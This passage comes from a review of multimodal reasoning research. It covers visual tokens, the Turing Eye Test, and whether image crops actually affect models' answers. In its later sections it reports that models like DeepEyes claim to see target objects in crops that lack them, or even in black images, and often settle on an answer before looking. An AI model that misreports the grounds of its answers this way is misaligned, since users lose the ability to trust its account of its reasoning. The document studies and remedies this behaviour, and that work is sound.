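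Better drawings also went with better answers. When Li and colleagues removed the training penalty for inaccurate image tokens, the share of maze moves drawn correctly fell from 93% to 64%, and answer accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. This suggests that the answers depended on the drawings, though the change in training could also have affected the answers directly. Each model had also been trained on thousands of grid puzzles like those in the test, so the results may not extend far beyond such puzzles.

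Some models may need helper images only during training. On a visual search test in *SelfThinker* (2026), ThinkMorph-7B lost 6.1 points without its helper image. SelfThinker, which was trained on such images, scored 99.0% with one and 98.9% without.

### The case against reasoning in words

In the position paper *Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that verbal reasoning can't recover visual information lost before it starts. The vision encoder processes the picture once, without adjusting to what the later reasoning will need. Its output is then converted into a form that suits a language model, and training favours details that are easy to put into words. If two pictures differ only in a fine geometric detail and end up with the same representation, later reasoning can't distinguish them.

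That last step is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how often such a loss occurs. To find out, Gao and colleagues built the Turing Eye Test, with 490 images that are easy to check by eye and hard to describe. There are four tasks:

- **HiddenText:** words that dissolve into detailed scenes when magnified.
- **3DCaptcha:** characters distorted in perspective or on curved surfaces.
- **ColorBlind:** dotted plates like those in tests of colour vision.
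- **ChineseLigatures:** single shapes made by fusing several Chinese characters.

The 15 models tested included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1. On the first try, 13 of them got nothing right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Seed-1.6 each read one of the 40 ligatures. Even with 32 tries per image, no model exceeded 5% on any task. Three worked examples in the prompt raised Gemini's ligature score from 2.5% to 7.5% and did almost nothing elsewhere.

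Scores this low show that the models couldn't see what they needed, but they don't show why. The best evidence on that comes from retraining one part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at a time:

| Part retrained | HiddenText | 3DCaptcha | ColorBlind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model only | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |

This clearly locates the problem in the encoder, but it counts against the paper's larger claim that the order of the steps is at fault. The retrained model still encodes the picture before it writes, yet it solves most of the problems. Gao and colleagues reply that the improvement did not carry over to new tasks in other visual styles, so the encoder had probably memorized patterns. They may be right, but memorization is a fault in what the encoder learned, and a model that reasoned while encoding the picture could have the same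 fault.

They also dismiss cropping and similar tools because the reasoning still takes place in text. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. Accuracy on HiddenText rose when they shrank the images, which they interpret as a sign that the models rely on coarse meaning. But shrinking an image is also like stepping back from it, which is how a person would find the word. A model that could resize images on its own might therefore do much better, but none of the cropping models the paper criticizes were among the 15 tested.

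All 15 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the near-zero scores are a poor guide to current models. The best newer models did well on Zhang's hard set of shapes, but those questions have two options and are easy to put into words, so we can't infer from this result how these models would do on the Turing Eye Test.

### Learning when to look and when to write

In *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model called L2T to choose visual steps, verbal steps or both. L2T writes visual tokens in the middle of its text, using a fixed vocabulary of image features, instead of running a crop tool.

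Training had three stages. The researchers first took records of tool use, converted each image that a tool had returned into visual tokens, and put these where the tool call had been. Qwen2.5-VL learned to imitate the result. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format. In the third stage, the reward also depended on the kind of step:

R = (0.9 · c + 0.1 · s) · c · f

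Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, f is 1 for the right format, and s, between 0 and 1, measures how well the mix of tokens suits the task. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and a correct, well-formatted one gets at least 0.9, so the choice of steps can add at most 0.1. Another part of the training favoured short rationales on questions the model usually got right and longer successful ones on questions it usually got wrong.

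The researchers labelled each training question as needing visual steps, verbal steps, both or neither, based on dataset type and some keywords. The model therefore did not learn on its own which tasks need visual steps.

These are averages over four benchmarks of each kind, calculated from the published scores. All the models have about 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Steps in the rationale | Perception | Reasoning |
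|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None required | 63.6% | 52.3% |
| Vision-R1 | Verbal | 69.6% | 55.6% |
| Thyme | Verbal, with image tools | 71.6% | 49.9% |
| DeepEyesV2 | Verbal, with image tools | 71.0% | 52.1% |
| L2T, ordinary reinforcement learning | Verbal and visual tokens | 70.5% | 55.3% |
| L2T, full training | Verbal and visual tokens | 71.2% | 56.5% |

Models that use tools usually do well on perception but fall behind on reasoning, a trade-off L2T avoids. Its throughput on very large images is also 3.6 times that of DeepEyesV2. But its choice between visual and written steps explains little of its accuracy. Without the reward for suitable steps, visual tokens fell from 31.8% to 21.9% of the rationale on perception tasks, while overall accuracy only went from 63.9% to 63.8%.

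The visual tokens may not matter much either. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with a meaningless token in the first stage, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on perception, which the tokens were meant to help, and by 1.1 on reasoning. The tokens do reflect the picture, but that doesn't show that the answers depend on them. In a test with 24 images, the token strings for an image and its mirror image were 72.8% alike, compared with 41.5% for unrelated images.

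The researchers got a clearer result when they deliberately overtrained the model. They trained it for longer and stopped filtering out easy questions, and its rationales shrank to a fixed template of about 10 tokens. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on perception and 12.2 on reasoning. The larger drop on reasoning fits the studies by Sprague and Jin and their colleagues, where written steps helped mainly with inference.

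Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort 8,230 of L2T's responses, and it attributed 1,758 of the 3,657 failures to misperception. These errors usually came early, and the rationales containing them were about as long as the correct ones. In one example, the model misread the picture, produced visual tokens to look again, and repeated its mistake. Chen and colleagues conclude that looking again is unlikely to recover evidence when perception is inadequate. This limit is almost inevitable for L2T, because it generates its visual tokens from what the encoder has already captured. A real crop has a better chance of recovering the evidence, since it returns to the original pixels.

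### Whether the crop affects the answer

Readers can also open a crop and see whether it contains the cart, whereas L2T's visual tokens give them no picture to check. But a crop that shows the right thing may not have influenced the answer.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the crops and the text each affect the answers of two open models, DeepEyes and PixelReasoner. It used V\*, a benchmark of small details in large photographs. When each crop was replaced with a wrong region of the same photograph and the text was left alone, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for DeepEyes and 1.6 for PixelReasoner, differences that could easily be due to chance. When the crops were kept and mistakes were put into the text, accuracy fell by 13.1 points for DeepEyes and 8.2 for PixelReasoner.

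They conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence. The design doesn't fully support this, because the text they held fixed may already have described the original crop. If a model had written "the cart is green" after looking at the right region, it could follow that sentence regardless of the replacement image, as most of Zhang's open models did.

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the first crop and letting the model write on from there. They checked whether it then claimed to see the object it was looking for:

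| Model | Denied the object when the crop showed it | Claimed to see it in a random crop without it | Claimed to see it in a black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.1% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| FaithTwI (their own model) | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

DeepEyes reported finding the object almost regardless of which image it received. CodeV denied seeing objects that were absent, but this doesn't show that it was careful, because it also denied seeing objects that were plainly there. Its developers had rewarded it for zooming in on the right region. Human annotators agreed with the automatic judge on 95.6% of the replaced images they checked.

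In this study's cart question, DeepEyes wrote that the cart was green, chose that option, and only then asked for a crop. It chose an answer before its first crop on 88.0% of questions, and its final answer was the same in 95.2% of those cases. Readers can see these early answers in the text. Early answering explains much less about PixelReasoner and CodeV, which did it on 21.8% and 8.2% of questions.

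Removing the tools made little difference to accuracy. On V\*, DeepEyes scored 81.8% with tools and 83.8% without, while PixelReasoner and CodeV each gained about three points from them. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) also found performance largely unchanged without tools, on tasks ranging from charts to mathematics. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) found that a minority of well-judged runs accounted for most of the gains across six models and five benchmarks.

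It would be wrong to conclude that crops never matter. The *VisualNeedle* researchers let nine larger models crop as usual but returned only black images. These are four of them:

| Model | *VisualNeedle*: no tools | Black crops | Real crops | V\*: black crops | Real crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 12.0% | 56.0% | 84.3% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 8.3% | 31.2% | 75.9% | 97.4% |
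| Qwen3.5-Plus | 15.0% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 80.6% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3% | 7.7% | 11.4% | 85.3% | 92.7% |

On *VisualNeedle*, the harder benchmark, the gains from cropping vanished when the crops were black, so the models must have been using what the real crops showed. On V\*, they could answer most questions from the whole picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues take the V\* scores as a sign that the models depended little on the crops, but all nine models still scored 5 to 21 points higher with real crops than with black ones. The black images may have caused some of that gap by hurting performance, since eight of the nine did worse on *VisualNeedle* with black crops than with no tools.

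It is therefore not a problem in itself if the answer doesn't change when the crop is useless, because the model may have seen enough already. But the model shouldn't claim to have found the object in a crop that doesn't show it, because that claim is ungrounded and misleads the reader about where the answer came from.

Zhao and colleagues think models learn this habit from training questions they can answer without zooming. When they repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy on V\* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its false claims about crops rose from 51.7% to 100%. They therefore trained FaithTwI only on questions where the right crop made the current model more accurate, which were 22.6% of the candidates. On a benchmark of very large images, FaithTwI scored 77.3% with its tools and 71.5% without them.

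Ablations suggest that a simpler step, training FaithTwI on 1,000 worked examples before reinforcement learning, did more to stop the false claims. Many of these examples include a description of a crop and whether the object is visible in it. Without them, the model's output described the object as visible in 96.3% of the crops that lacked it. With them, but without the selection of questions and the extra reward for answering directly when possible, the rate was 7.4%.
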